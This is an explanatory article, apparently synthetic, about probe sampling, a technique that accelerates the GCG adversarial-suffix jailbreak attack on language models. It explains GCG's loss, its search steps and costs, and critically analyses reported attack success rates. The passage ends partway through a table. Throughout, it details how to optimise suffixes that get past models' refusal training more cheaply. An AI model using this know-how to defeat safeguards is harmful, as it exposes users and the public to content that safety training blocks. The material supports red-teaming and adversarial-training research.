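# Probe sampling: speeding up the GCG jailbreak attack with a small draft model

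## How GCG searches for a suffix, and why it is slow

Probe sampling is an algorithm that speeds up Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), an automated attack on the safety training of large language models. GCG searches for a suffix, a short string that an attacker adds to the end of a request to make a model comply when it would normally refuse. *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) introduced the attack, and researchers were still using it in 2026 to measure how well models resist. The search is slow and can occupy a data-centre GPU for more than an hour for a single request. *Accelerating Greedy Coordinate Gradient and General Prompt Optimization via Probe Sampling* (Zhao, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) introduced probe sampling, which cuts that time by using a much smaller model to discard most of the strings that GCG would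 otherwise check with the full model.

### Jailbreaks and white-box access

Developers train chat models to refuse some requests, such as those for help with a crime. A jailbreak is an input that gets around this training. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, defines it as a direct prompting attack "intended to circumvent restrictions placed on model outputs", where "direct" means the attacker is the model's user.

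People wrote the early jailbreaks by hand. They set up role-play scenarios, encoded the request in Base64, or told the model to open its answer with agreement. These tricks take a lot of effort to devise, and Zou and colleagues point out that developers can often patch them easily. Manual work also limits defenders. In *HarmBench*, a benchmark for comparing attacks and defences, Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024) complain that companies rely on manual red teaming (attacking one's own system to find its flaws) and that people cannot cover the range of situations a model will meet. A program can work through hundreds of requests, then repeat the process for the next version of the model.

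GCG is a white-box attack: the attacker has full knowledge of the model, including its weights. In a black-box attack, the attacker can only send inputs and read outputs. GCG needs the weights because it computes gradients through the network. Developers have the weights of their own models, and anyone can get those of an open-weight model such as Meta's Llama 2. Outsiders can't run GCG directly on closed models, but a suffix found on one model sometimes works on another. Zou and colleagues optimised a handful of suffixes on open models and tried them on closed ones with 388 test requests. At least one suffix worked for 86.6% of the requests on GPT-3.5 and for 2.1% on Claude 2.

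### The objective

To search automatically, GCG needs a number that measures how close a suffix is to working. Call the request x and the suffix s. The attacker also writes down y, a compliant opening for the model's reply. If x is "Explain how to do TASK", then y might be "Sure, here is how to do TASK". GCG looks for the suffix that minimises the loss

L(s) = −log p(y | x, s)

where p(y | x, s) is the probability that the target model, the model under attack, begins its reply with y when its input is x followed by s. A probability of 0.01 gives a loss of about 4.6 and a probability of 0.9 gives about 0.1, so lower is better for the attacker. Language models predict text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, and the loss is therefore a sum over the tokens of y:

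L(s) = −Σᵢ log p(yᵢ | x, s, y₁, …, yᵢ₋₁)

Because the attacker fixes y in advance, the model can score all the tokens of y in a single forward pass (one run of the network from input to output) without generating any text.

GCG targets only the opening of the reply because Zou and colleagues expected that a model which has begun to comply will usually continue. They considered targeting a complete harmful answer but rejected the idea because it would single out one text when many others would serve the attacker as well. The target y repeats the request because the first word alone would be too loose a target. A suffix that told the model to forget the request and tell a joke would also make "Sure" a likely first word. The loss is still only a proxy for what the attacker wants, since a low value means that the compliant opening is likely but guarantees nothing about the rest of the reply.

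### One iteration

In the standard setup the suffix has a fixed length of 20 tokens and starts out as filler. The obvious way to improve it would be to try every possible change of one token and keep the best. But vocabularies run from about 30,000 to 150,000 tokens, so even the smallest would require some 600,000 forward passes for a single improvement. GCG uses the gradient to draw up a shortlist first. One iteration goes like this:

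1. Run the target model once forward and once backward on the current suffix. The backward pass yields the gradient of the loss with respect to the choice of token at each position.
2. At each of the 20 positions, list the K = 256 replacement tokens for which the gradient predicts the lowest loss. This makes 5,120 possible changes.
3. Build B = 512 candidates. Each is a copy of the current suffix with one token changed, the position picked at random and the new token drawn at random from that position's list.
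4. Compute the loss of every candidate with the target model, which takes 512 forward passes.
5. Make the candidate with the lowest loss the new suffix, and start again.

Zou and colleagues ran 500 iterations. GCG tests only about a tenth of its shortlist in each iteration, so chance already plays a large part in the search. Step 5 compares the 512 candidates with each other, not with the current suffix, so the loss goes up if all of them are worse.

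GCG differs only slightly from AutoPrompt, a 2020 method that picks one position in advance and tries replacements only there. GCG spreads its candidates over all positions, which works much better. With 512 candidates per iteration for both methods, Zou and colleagues got Llama-2-7B-chat to output an exact target string in 57% of cases with GCG and 3% with AutoPrompt.

Step 4 takes the most computation, but GCG cannot skip it and make the change that the gradient ranks first, because tokens are discrete. A gradient describes how a function responds to a tiny change in its input, and replacing one token with another is never a tiny change.

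GCG obtains a gradient anyway by treating the choice of token as if it were continuous. It represents the token at a given position by a one-hot vector, a list as long as the vocabulary with a 1 in the current token's place and 0 everywhere else. The model multiplies this vector by its table of embeddings (the numerical vectors that stand for tokens), and everything after that is ordinary continuous arithmetic, so the loss has a slope in each entry of the list. Write g(v) for the slope in the entry of token v, and let u be the current token. The linear estimate of the loss after replacing u with v is then

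L(s) + g(v) − g(u)

and since g(u) is the same for every replacement at that position, GCG only has to rank the tokens by g(v).

This estimate is good for a small step away from u. A real replacement moves the whole 1 from one entry to another, and over that distance the loss can curve in any direction. Suppose the current loss is 2.10 and the linear estimate is 1.70 for one candidate and 1.85 for another. The measured losses might be 2.30 and 1.95, so the candidate with the better estimate would raise the loss. HotFlip, an early attack on text classifiers, followed the gradient alone and always made the top-ranked swap. AutoPrompt and GCG added the check by forward pass because, in the words of Zhao and colleagues, the gradient is "by no means an accurate estimation of the resulting loss". *Fast Adversarial Attacks with Gradient Prediction* (2026) replaces the exact gradient in step 2 with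 a predicted one but keeps the loss check.

### Counting the cost

Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Under Pressure*, give a formula that shows where the computation goes. They count it in floating-point operations (FLOPs), which do not depend on the hardware. A forward pass through a model with N parameters on L tokens costs about 2NL FLOPs, and they charge the gradient computation, generously, as three forward passes. Leaving aside the cost of generating and judging replies, an iteration with B candidates comes to roughly

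(B + 3) × 2NL

With B = 512, the gradient accounts for 3 parts in 515, or 0.6%, of the compute, so eliminating it would save almost nothing. Halving the number of candidates that the target model has to score would nearly halve the compute.

GCG is slow because it runs many iterations for each request. With 512 candidates per iteration and 500 iterations, it evaluates 256,000 candidates for a single request. Zhao and colleagues measured 9.2 seconds per iteration for Llama-2-7B-chat, a seven-billion-parameter model, on one Nvidia A100 GPU. At that rate, one request takes 4,600 seconds, or about 1.3 hours, and a test with 100 requests would take more than five days on the same GPU.

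These timings depend on the code and the model as well as the algorithm. In the same experiments, Vicuna-7B, an open model of the same size, took 4.8 seconds per iteration, or 40 minutes per request. Mazeika and colleagues, who rewrote parts of the GCG code, report 20 minutes per request for 7-billion-parameter models on an A100, and still call the attack "extremely slow". A speedup factor is therefore meaningful only relative to the baseline used to calculate it.

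### AdvBench and the attack success rate

The requests in these experiments come from AdvBench, a benchmark that Zou and colleagues built for their paper. Half of it consists of 500 harmful strings, which are pieces of offensive or dangerous text, 16 tokens long on average. The attacker has to make the model output a given string exactly, and the optimised tokens make up the entire prompt because there is no request to append them to. The other half consists of 500 harmful behaviors, which are instructions, and the attacker succeeds if the model makes a reasonable attempt to carry one out.

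The experimenters report results for both GCG and probe sampling on the first 100 items. They test the behaviors in two ways. In the individual test, GCG optimises a separate suffix for each request. In the multiple test, it optimises one suffix for 25 requests together by summing their gradients and losses, and the experimenters then try that suffix on 100 requests that were not used in the search.

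The attack success rate (ASR) is the percentage of test requests on which the attack works. It depends on how success is judged, so ASRs from different papers are hard to compare. Zou and colleagues allowed for human judgment on the harmful behaviors. Zhao and colleagues counted an output as harmful if it contained none of a list of stock refusal phrases, such as "I'm sorry", "I apologize" and "As an". This rule takes little compute and is easy to reproduce, but it is crude. When Mazeika and colleagues checked AdvBench's refusal matching against human labels, the two agreed only about 70% of the time. For unmodified GCG on Llama-2-7B-chat, in the individual test, Zou and colleagues report an ASR of 56% and Zhao and colleagues report 69%. The looser refusal-phrase rule may explain part of that gap, though neither group isolated the cause.

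### Who needs a faster attack

The time an attack takes per request limits how much testers can learn. NIST warns that current evaluations may underestimate the weaknesses open to attackers "with more time, resourcing, or luck", and when an attack takes an hour per request, testers are tempted to try few requests or stop early. Ehghaghi and colleagues ran GCG with 128 candidates and at most ten iterations, a small fraction of the standard effort. A run over 200 requests still took 3 to 10 GPU hours, compared with 0.5 to 1 for each of the two other attacks they tried. They argue that testers should report computation along with ASR, because a model broken on the first attempt can get the same score as one broken on the tenth.

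A faster GCG costs less to run, including for people who want to misuse a model. Zhao and colleagues address this briefly, writing that they knew of no model that could be used for real-world harm with their algorithm but not without it. That seems partly fair, since the slower attack was already public, but it does not account for attackers who could not have afforded to run it.

Faster attacks are needed most in adversarial training, where developers attack a model during training and teach it to refuse the attacks that succeed. Because the model keeps changing, developers have to keep generating new attacks. *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (2026) describes adversarial training as often impractical for language models because discrete attacks like GCG take so much computation to generate.

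R2D2, a training method from Mazeika and colleagues, uses fewer GCG iterations by keeping a pool of 180 attack prompts instead of starting each batch from scratch. Before each update of the model, it takes eight prompts from the pool and improves each with five GCG iterations. The whole training run took 128 GPU hours. Running eight full GCG attacks before each of the 500 updates, at 20 minutes per prompt, would have taken over 1,300. The resulting model had an ASR of 5.9% under GCG, compared with 31.8% for Llama 2 7B Chat. Its robustness improved less against attacks that do not resemble GCG.

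Other researchers avoid discrete search during training by perturbing the embeddings directly. This makes the problem continuous and is, according to *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs* (2026), orders of magnitude more efficient, with considerable gains in robustness to discrete attacks. But *SecPO* (2026), which trains models to ignore malicious instructions planted in the data they process, tested six such configurations on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and found that none did better than plain training on a fixed set of text attacks. Attacks succeeded between 2.2% and 7.0% of the time on the six resulting models, compared with 1.8% after the plain training. The remaining experiments returned to discrete text attacks, partly for this reason and partly because a real attacker has to send text.

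## How the draft model screens the candidates

Probe sampling changes only the step in which GCG computes the loss of its 512 candidates. The gradient, the shortlist and the random draw of candidates stay the same. The method adds a draft model, a much smaller language model that computes the same loss on the same candidates with a fraction of the compute. In the main experiments this is GPT-2, a 2019 model with 124 million parameters, less than a fiftieth of the size of Llama-2-7B-chat. GPT-2's losses are useful only if they rank the candidates in roughly the same order as the target model's losses would.

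### The algorithm

Each iteration begins with B candidates and goes like this:

1. The draft model computes the loss of all B candidates. In parallel, the target model computes the loss of a probe set, which consists of k = B/16 candidates picked at random.
2. The algorithm ranks the probe set twice, once by draft loss and once by target loss, and computes the agreement score α from the differences between the two rankings.
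3. It keeps the (1 − α)B/R candidates with the lowest draft loss, or a single candidate if that number is below one. This is the filtered set, and R is a constant that the user chooses.
4. The target model computes the loss of every candidate in the filtered set.
5. The candidate with the lowest target loss, out of the probe set and the filtered set together, becomes the new suffix.

The standard settings are B = 512, k = 32 and R = 8. The mean α with GPT-2 was 0.45, for which step 3 keeps 0.55 × 512 / 8, or about 35 candidates. The target model therefore scores 32 + 35 = 67 candidates instead of 512. (About two of the 35 will usually be in the probe set already, and the published algorithm scores them again.)

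The draft model adds little computation. GPT-2 is so small that 512 passes through it take about as much compute as nine through a seven-billion-parameter model. If the gradient counts as three passes, as before, an iteration of probe sampling takes the equivalent of about 79 target passes, compared with 515 for plain GCG.

A probe set of 32 can represent all 512 candidates because the candidates are so similar. Each changes one token of the same suffix, so any two differ in at most two places. Zhao and colleagues call this locality, and they argue that two models that agree on a random sample of such similar strings will probably agree on the rest. They measure agreement again in every iteration because a suffix from elsewhere in the search may be very different, and the models may agree on it much more or much less.

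Including the probe set in step 5 requires no extra runs of the target model, which has already scored those candidates, and it gives some protection against a bad draft model. If the draft model's ranking were no better than random, the iteration would amount to plain GCG with far fewer candidates. The search would progress more slowly, but it would still select candidates by the target model's loss.

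### What it borrows from speculative decoding

The idea of a draft model comes from speculative decoding, a way to generate text faster. A language model normally needs one forward pass per token and must finish each token before starting the next. Leviathan, Kalman and Matias (2022), in *Fast Inference from Transformers via Speculative Decoding*, let a small model write several tokens ahead and had the large model check them all in a single pass. If the small model gave a token probability q and the large model gives it p, the algorithm accepts the token with probability min(1, p/q). At the first rejection, it discards the rest of the draft and draws a replacement for the rejected token from a corrected distribution. The output therefore has exactly the same distribution as the large model's own text, whichever small model wrote the draft. The method made the 11-billion-parameter model T5-XXL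 two to three times faster. Chen, Borgeaud and colleagues (2023), in *Accelerating Large Language Model Decoding with Speculative Sampling*, independently developed the same idea and made the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla 2 to 2.5 times faster.

None of this applies directly to GCG, because GCG doesn't generate text and already scores the whole compliant opening in a single pass. Its candidates are separate alternatives rather than successive tokens of one text, so there is no sequence for a draft model to generate in advance.

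Probe sampling also saves time in a different way from speculative decoding. Text generation often leaves a chip's arithmetic units idle while they wait for data from memory, and speculative decoding uses that idle capacity. It can increase the total amount of arithmetic. By the formulas of Leviathan and colleagues, if the large model accepts 80% of the tokens and the small one drafts five at a time, each large-model pass yields 3.7 tokens on average, but the arithmetic goes up by 63%. GCG scores its candidates in big batches, which leave much less capacity idle, so saving time there requires doing less arithmetic. Probe sampling does less because it never runs the target model on most candidates.

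Probe sampling gives up speculative decoding's guarantee that a poor draft model only slows generation. *Faster LLM Inference via Sequential Monte Carlo* (2026) explains that speculative decoding's output follows the target model exactly, and that more draft tokens survive each round when the two models are closer. Probe sampling has no equivalent check. To confirm that it had found the best of the 512 candidates, the target model would have to score all the discarded ones, which would eliminate the speedup. A poor draft model can therefore make the attack weaker as well as slower.

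### Two versions of the agreement score

Zhao and colleagues describe α as Spearman's rank correlation, a standard measure of how similar two rankings are. Its usual formula, when there are no ties, is

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (k(k² − 1))

where d is the difference between a candidate's two ranks. It is 1 for identical rankings, about 0 for unrelated ones and −1 when one ranking is the reverse of the other. Working with ranks makes sense here because the losses of two very different models are on different scales.

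The formula that Zhao and colleagues print, however, is

α = 1 − 3Σd² / (k(k² − 1))

with a 3 in place of the 6. This equals (1 + ρ)/2, which squeezes the range from −1 to 1 into 0 to 1. The code in their appendix does something else: it computes ρ with a library function and uses the result as it is.

Suppose the probe set had only four candidates, which the target model ranks 1, 2, 3, 4 and the draft model ranks 2, 1, 4, 3. Every rank difference d is 1 or −1, so Σd² = 4, and k(k² − 1) = 60. The printed formula gives α = 0.8 and the code gives 0.6. With B = 512 and R = 8, the filtered set would have 12 candidates under the formula and 25 under the code.

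The difference also affects how to interpret the reported mean of 0.45. Under the printed formula, it corresponds to ρ = −0.10, so GPT-2's ranking would be practically unrelated to Llama 2's and the filter would be no better than a random draw. Under the formula in the code, 0.45 is itself the correlation between the two rankings, which is moderate and positive.

The code's version is more plausible. Sheared-LLaMA, another draft model, is a pruned copy of Llama 2 and had a mean α of 0.35. Under the printed formula its ρ would be −0.30, so it would have tended to rank Llama 2's best candidates near the bottom, yet it produced the most successful attack. Zhao and colleagues also write that an α near 0 means little agreement, which is true of ρ, but the printed formula gives 0 only when the rankings are exact opposites.

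The appendix listing doesn't settle which version the experiments used, because it is a sketch that contains syntax errors and omits the rule that at least one candidate must survive. Anyone who reimplements the method has to choose between the code, which keeps 35 candidates at ρ = 0.45, and the printed formula, which would keep 17.

### How many candidates to keep

To choose the settings, Zhao and colleagues ran the attack on 100 AdvBench requests held out from the test set. Plain GCG had an ASR of 66% on these and took 9.16 seconds per iteration. In one test they varied R. In another they kept R at 8 and replaced the measured α with a constant, so every iteration kept the same number of candidates. The two tests are easier to compare when the results are sorted by how many candidates survive. For the measured α, that number is an estimate based on the mean α of 0.45.

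| Setting | Candidates kept | ASR (%) | Seconds per iteration |
|---|---|---|---|
| R = 64, measured α | 4 | 60 | 2.01 |
| R = 8, α fixed at 0.9 | 6 | 70 | 2.17 |
| R = 16, measured α | 17 | 70 | 2.31 |
| R = 8, α fixed at 0.6 | 25 | 77 | 2.41 |
| **R = 8, measured α** | **35** | **85** | **2.60** |
| R = 8, α fixed at 0.3 | 44 | 75 | 2.71 |
| R = 8, α fixed at 0 | 64 | 81 | 3.01 |
| R = 4, measured α | 70 | 81 | 3.02 |
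| R = 2, measured α | 140 | 76 | 3.41 |
| R = 1, measured α | 281 | 79 | 5.19 |
| Plain GCG | all 512 | 66 | 9.16 |

The time per iteration rises steadily with the number of candidates kept. Even with only four kept, an iteration took two seconds, so a stricter filter could not have made it much faster.

The ASR is harder to explain. Probe sampling does worst with very small filtered sets, as expected if the filter discards good candidates. But every setting except R = 64 beat plain GCG, which doesn't filter candidates at all. Zhao and colleagues suggest that screening adds useful randomness to a greedy search, and that R = 8 adds the right amount. The R = 1 result doesn't fit this explanation well. At that setting, the target model still scores about 300 of the 512 candidates, including those the draft model ranks best, so the search should behave much like plain GCG, yet its ASR was 13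 points higher.

Measuring α in every iteration scored 85%, better than all four constants, which scored between 70% and 81%. The closest comparisons are the constant 0.6, which keeps slightly fewer candidates and reached 77%, and 0.3, which keeps slightly more and reached 75%. That is a decent gap, but it depends entirely on the 85% run, and with 100 requests, luck could easily change a score by several points. In another comparison from the table, keeping 64 candidates in every iteration gave practically the same ASR and time as keeping a varying number that averages about 70. The 85% run is also the reference point in all the other design tests, so if it was lucky, every alternative looks worse than it is.

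The variation in α, which had a standard deviation of 0.11, may be noise. Zhao and colleagues take it as a sign that agreement differs between candidate sets, but they compute each correlation from only 32 candidates. If the true ρ were 0.45 in every iteration, chance alone would give the measured values a standard deviation of about 0.15. The 0.11 is therefore no evidence that the underlying agreement changes, unless it describes averages over many iterations, which they don't specify. Since successive suffixes differ by only one token, locality also suggests that agreement should change slowly. Measuring it every tenth iteration might work just as well, though they did not try this.

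In practice, adapting the filtered set's size to α changes the workload only slightly. The set has 35 candidates when α is at its mean, and 28 or 42 when α is one standard deviation above or below it. Most of the reduction comes from R, which limits the set to 64 candidates even when α is 0.

### Other ways to measure agreement

Three other correlation measures took about as long as Spearman's but had lower ASRs:

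| Measure | ASR (%) | Seconds per iteration |
|---|---|---|
| Spearman's ρ | 85 | 2.60 |
| Goodman and Kruskal's gamma | 79 | 2.43 |
| Kendall's tau | 74 | 2.53 |
| Pearson's correlation | 70 | 2.47 |

Pearson's correlation uses the losses themselves, so a few extreme values can dominate it, and its last place is unsurprising. Gamma and tau both check whether the two models put each pair of candidates in the same order. If C pairs are in the same order and D are in opposite orders, gamma is (C − D)/(C + D), while tau divides C − D by the total number of pairs. The denominators differ only if some candidates have exactly equal losses, which should be rare. Gamma and tau should therefore have given nearly identical scores and the same filtered sets, and the five-point gap between them is probably chance. Spearman's ρ leads gamma by six points, which is not much more, so that lead may also be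 chance.

### Choosing a draft model

Zhao and colleagues tried seven draft models, all with Llama-2-7B-chat as the target. The number of candidates kept is again estimated from the mean α.

| Draft model | Parameters | Mean α | Candidates kept | ASR (%) | Seconds per iteration | GPUs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sheared-LLaMA | 1.3B | 0.35 | 41 | 91 | 3.93 | 2 |
| GPT-2 | 124M | 0.45 | 35 | 85 | 2.60 | 1 |
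| BART | 406M | 0.46 | 34 | 76 | 2.93 | 1 |
| GPT-Neo | 125M | 0.51 | 31 | 81 | 2.82 | 1 |
| TinyLlama | 1.1B | 0.52 | 30 | 72 | 3.38 | 2 |
| Phi-1.5 | 1.3B | 0.52 | 30 | 82 | 4.83 | 2 |
| Flan-T5 | 248M | 0.61 | 24 | 57 | 3.89 | 1 |

ASR tends to fall as α rises, which suggests that α doesn't measure how good a draft model is. Flan-T5 agreed most with Llama 2 but had the lowest ASR, nine points below plain GCG, while Sheared-LLaMA agreed least and had the highest. Spearman's ρ between α and ASR is about −0.8, although seven models are too few for a precise estimate.

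Zhao and colleagues do not address this in their discussion. They write that all the draft models still beat plain GCG's 66%, which is wrong for Flan-T5, and they mention results for a Mistral model that is not in their table. They attribute the weaker results to models being very different from Llama 2, but a very different model should have a low α, and Flan-T5 had the highest.

A higher α keeps fewer candidates, which could explain part of the 34-point gap in ASR between Flan-T5 and Sheared-LLaMA. Screening with Flan-T5 left about 24 candidates per iteration for the target model to evaluate, compared with about 41 for Sheared-LLaMA. But the number of candidates probably explains only a small part of the gap. With GPT-2 as the draft model and α held constant, keeping 25 candidates gave an ASR of 77% and keeping 44 gave 75%.

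A more likely problem is that α measures agreement over the whole ranking, while the filter depends only on agreement at the top. If the draft model ranked the target model's best probe candidate tenth but kept the other 31 in the same order, Σd² would be 90 and ρ would be 0.98. The algorithm would treat this as near-perfect agreement and keep only one of the 512 candidates, despite the error at the top. A draft model that is good at identifying bad candidates but poor at separating the promising ones could therefore get a high α and still be a poor filter. We don't know whether this is true of Flan-T5, because Zhao and colleagues report only the overall score. It would be difficult to measure agreement at the top directly with so few probe candidates, because only about two of 32 random candidates would be among the target model's best 35.

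So a tester can't pick a draft model by its α and has to compare the resulting attacks. Being related to the target model may be a better guide. Chen and colleagues recommend a smaller version of the target model as the draft for speculative decoding, and Sheared-LLaMA is close to that for Llama 2. But running 512 candidates through its 1.3 billion parameters takes as much compute as 95 passes through the target, more than all the target passes that remain after screening. Sheared-LLaMA also needed a second GPU, which brought each iteration to 7.9 GPU-seconds, compared with 9.2 for plain GCG. GPT-2 scored six points lower but took 2.6 seconds per iteration on one GPU.

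## What was measured: speed and attack success

In their main experiments, Zhao and colleagues attacked Llama-2-7B-chat and Vicuna-7B on the first 100 strings and the first 100 behaviors in AdvBench, with GPT-2 as the draft model. Every attack ran for 500 iterations, so a speedup per iteration is also a speedup per request. Each attack used one A100 GPU with 80 GB of memory. Probe sampling needed about as much memory as plain GCG, because the target model's smaller batches offset the memory used by the draft model.

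The paper compares plain GCG, GCG with simulated annealing (an older search technique), probe sampling, and probe sampling with annealing. Times in the table are seconds per iteration, with the speedup over plain GCG in brackets. For the multiple test, the first attack success rate (ASR) is for the requests used to find the suffix, and the second is for 100 new requests.

| Target and method | Strings: ASR (%) | Strings: time | Behaviors, individual: ASR (%) | Behaviors, multiple: ASR (%) | Behaviors: time | Behaviors: FLOPs (trillions) |
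|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Llama 2:** GCG | 57 | 8.9 | 69 | 88 / 84 | 9.2 | 202.3 |
| GCG + annealing | 55 | 2.4 (3.9×) | 68 | 92 / 88 | 2.7 (3.4×) | 50.6 |
| Probe sampling | 69 | 2.2 (4.1×) | 81 | 92 / 93 | 2.6 (3.5×) | 40.7 |
| Both | 64 | 1.4 (6.3×) | 74 | 96 / 91 | 1.6 (5.6×) | 32.3 |
| **Vicuna:** GCG | 88 | 4.1 | 99 | 100 / 98 | 4.8 | 106.8 |
| GCG + annealing | 89 | 1.5 (2.7×) | 98 | 92 / 94 | 2.1 (2.3×) | 46.2 |
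| Probe sampling | 91 | 1.7 (2.4×) | 100 | 96 / 98 | 2.3 (2.1×) | 53.2 |
| Both | 93 | 1.1 (3.6×) | 100 | 96 / 99 | 1.5 (3.2×) | 24.7 |

### How much of the speedup comes from annealing

The headline speedup of 5.6 times is for Llama 2 on the harmful behaviors, and it combines probe sampling with annealing. Annealing alone made GCG 3.4 times faster there, and probe sampling alone made it 3.5 times faster. Adding probe sampling to annealed GCG cut the time per iteration from 2.7 to 1.6 seconds, making it 1.7 times faster. A full request takes 77 minutes with plain GCG, about 22 with either technique alone, and 13 with both.

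On Vicuna, annealing alone was slightly faster than probe sampling alone, so speed by itself is a weak reason to choose probe sampling over annealing. They differed more in attack success rate on Llama 2, where probe sampling reached 81% on the behaviors and 69% on the strings, compared with 68% and 55% for annealing.

Readers can easily miss how much annealing contributes. In their code's instructions, Zhao and colleagues write that probe sampling will reproduce an ASR of 96% and a speedup of 5.6 on Llama 2 in the multiple test. Both figures come from the version with annealing. The ASR was 96% on the requests used in the search and 91% on new ones.

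Simulated annealing is a way to stop a search from getting stuck at a solution that no small change improves. It always accepts a change that lowers the loss, and it accepts a change that raises the loss by ΔL with probability

exp(−ΔL/T)

where T, the temperature, falls as the search goes on. A change that raises the loss by 0.1 has a 37% chance of acceptance at T = 0.1 and less than a 1% chance at T = 0.02.

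This rule does not itself shorten an iteration. It needs the loss of the new suffix, so GCG still has to score its candidates before applying it. Yet on Llama 2, the FLOPs per iteration fell from 202 trillion to 51 trillion. If a forward pass used the same number of FLOPs in both cases, the lower total is enough to score about 126 candidates instead of 512. The same calculation for Vicuna gives about 220 candidates.

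The annealed runs must therefore have done less work on the candidates, but Zhao and colleagues don't explain how. They write only that annealing has a complementary benefit and that they tuned its combination with probe sampling on the held-out requests. The instructions for the code describe annealing as a single on/off setting. The annealed runs may have used a smaller candidate set. If so, lowering B in ordinary GCG could produce much of the 3.4× speedup, and the acceptance rule would contribute little to it.

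### Why the time falls less than the work

With probe sampling alone, the target model scores about 67 candidates per iteration instead of 512, which is 7.6 times fewer. On the Llama 2 behaviors, FLOPs fell by a factor of 5.0 and time by a factor of 3.5.

The draft model and the gradient account for some of the gap between 7.6 and 5.0. With both included, the standard settings should still reduce FLOPs by a factor of about 6.5, so the real runs did more work than those settings imply. The discrepancy is larger on Vicuna, where FLOPs on the behaviors only halved. Even if GPT-2 had ranked the candidates in the reverse of Vicuna's order, the standard settings would have kept 128 of them and reduced FLOPs by a factor of 3. Either the Vicuna runs used looser settings, or the FLOP counts include something that the simple formula leaves out.

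Plain GCG on Llama 2 takes about 18 milliseconds per candidate. At that pace, 67 candidates would take 1.2 seconds, but an iteration of probe sampling took 2.6 seconds. One reason is that GPT-2's 512 passes take about as long as the target model takes to score the 32 candidates in the probe set, despite needing much less arithmetic. The two jobs can run in parallel, but the target model can't start on the filtered set until both are done. Small batches also tend to use a GPU less efficiently than large ones. Zhao and colleagues tried PyTorch's compiler, which reduces the overhead of launching many separate GPU operations, but it saved only 0.06 seconds.

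Gray Swan, a company outside the research group, also tested probe sampling. Its founding team includes some of GCG's inventors, and its open-source implementation of the attack, *nanoGCG* (2024), offers probe sampling as an option. Gray Swan reached "up to 2.9x speedup" and contrasts this with the paper's 5.6. The paper's 3.5 without annealing is a fairer comparison, since annealing is not among nanoGCG's documented settings. Gray Swan's baseline may also have been faster, because nanoGCG by default stores the target model's intermediate results for the text before the suffix instead of recomputing them for every candidate. Each evaluation then takes less compute, which leaves less for probe sampling to save. Gray Swan doesn't give the models, hardware or settings behind the 2.9.

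People who use the library may want to check the value of R. The default is 8, as in the paper, but the usage example sets it to 64, which gave the lowest ASR in the paper's test of R.

### Whether the attack also became stronger

Zhao and colleagues claim that probe sampling speeds up GCG while matching or improving its ASR. The table has one small exception for probe sampling: on Vicuna, the ASR on the requests used in the multiple test's search fell from 100% to 96%, a difference of one request out of 25. Plain GCG already succeeds on nearly everything with Vicuna, so the evidence for an improvement has to come from Llama 2, where probe sampling raised the ASR by 12 percentage points on both the strings and the individual behaviors.

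With 100 requests, chance alone can produce sizeable differences. If the two runs are independent, the standard error of the difference between 69% and 81% is

√(0.69 × 0.31/100 + 0.81 × 0.19/100) ≈ 0.061

or 6.1 points. The gain of 12 points is about two standard errors, which is borderline. The gain on the strings is about 1.8 standard errors, and pooling the two tests gives 2.6, so luck is an unlikely explanation for the whole difference. A comparison request by request would be more precise, because both attacks faced the same requests, but Zhao and colleagues report only totals. With annealing added, the gains over plain GCG shrink to 5 and 7 points, which are no more than about one standard error each.

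In the multiple test, the ASR on new requests rose from 84% to 93%, but each figure describes one suffix tried on 100 requests. A second search might have found a much better or worse suffix, and the calculation above doesn't account for that.

More runs would help, because the attack success rate varies with the random seed. Tan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *The Resurgence of GCG Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models*, repeated each attack ten times with different seeds. On AdvBench, the standard deviation of the success rate was between 2 and 5 points, depending on the model and on how they judged success.

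Three of the ASRs that Zhao and colleagues report for plain GCG are identical to those in the original GCG paper by Zou and colleagues: 88% on the strings and 99% on the behaviors for Vicuna, and 57% on the strings for Llama 2. Separate runs of a random search would rarely agree so closely. Zhao and colleagues may have rerun the same code with the same seeds or taken the figures from the earlier paper. If they took the figures, some of the gain on the strings could come from differences in software.

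They also tried suffixes found on Llama 2 against Vicuna and Mistral, another open model. They concluded that, with suitable settings, probe sampling has little effect on transfer, but that suffixes transfer less well when the ASR on Llama 2 itself is low, as it is with R = 64. The comparison seems to mix two sets of requests. The ASR listed for plain GCG on Llama 2, 69%, is its result on the test requests, but the figures for probe sampling (85% with GPT-2, 91% with Sheared-LLaMA and 57% with Flan-T5) match the held-out requests, on which plain GCG scored 66%. If the transfer results come from the same runs, the methods were tested on different requests, and small differences between the methods mean little.

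### What refusal matching counts as success

Except on the harmful strings, these attack success rates (ASRs) count any response without a listed refusal phrase as a success. That can include gibberish, an answer to a different question, or a refusal in unusual words.

Tan and colleagues measured how much difference this makes by running GCG on small open models and judging the same replies twice, once by refusal matching and once by asking GPT-4o whether the reply was harmful. On AdvBench, the ASR for Qwen2.5-0.5B was 93.3% by refusal matching and 62.6% by GPT-4o. For Llama-3.2-1B it was 68.7% and 39.9%. GPT-4o therefore rejected about a third of the apparent successes for Qwen and about two-fifths for Llama. The gap was smaller on requests for harmful code, where the ASR for Llama-3.2-1B was 80.6% by refusal matching and 63.4% by GPT-4o. GPT-4o also makes mistakes, but unlike refusal matching,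 its judgment is based on the content of the reply.

Refusal matching works even less well on newer models that write out their reasoning before they answer. Tan and colleagues also attacked GPT-OSS-20B, an open reasoning model from OpenAI. Refusal matching was useless there because the model's reasoning rarely contains the stock refusal phrases, so they judged the attacks with GPT-4o alone and found an ASR of 4.0%.

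The same discount may not suit every figure in the main table, because probe sampling and plain GCG find different suffixes, and one method's suffixes might produce more gibberish. The gain from 69% to 81% could therefore be larger or smaller under a better judge. The results on harmful strings avoid this problem if Zhao and colleagues required an exact match, as Zou and colleagues did, and the two papers' identical baselines suggest that they did. In that case, the gain from 57% to 69% is cleaner evidence that the attack improved, although it is statistically weaker.

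### Where the extra successes come from

It is surprising that a shortcut should improve the attack at all. Zhao and colleagues credit the randomness that screening adds, and compare it to the noise in training neural networks on small random batches of data, which can help. Their own test of the probe set's size makes this hard to believe. They ran it on the held-out requests with Llama 2 as the target:

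| Probe set size k | ASR (%) | Seconds per iteration |
|---|---|---|
| 8 (B/64) | 64 | 2.10 |
| 16 (B/32) | 72 | 2.57 |
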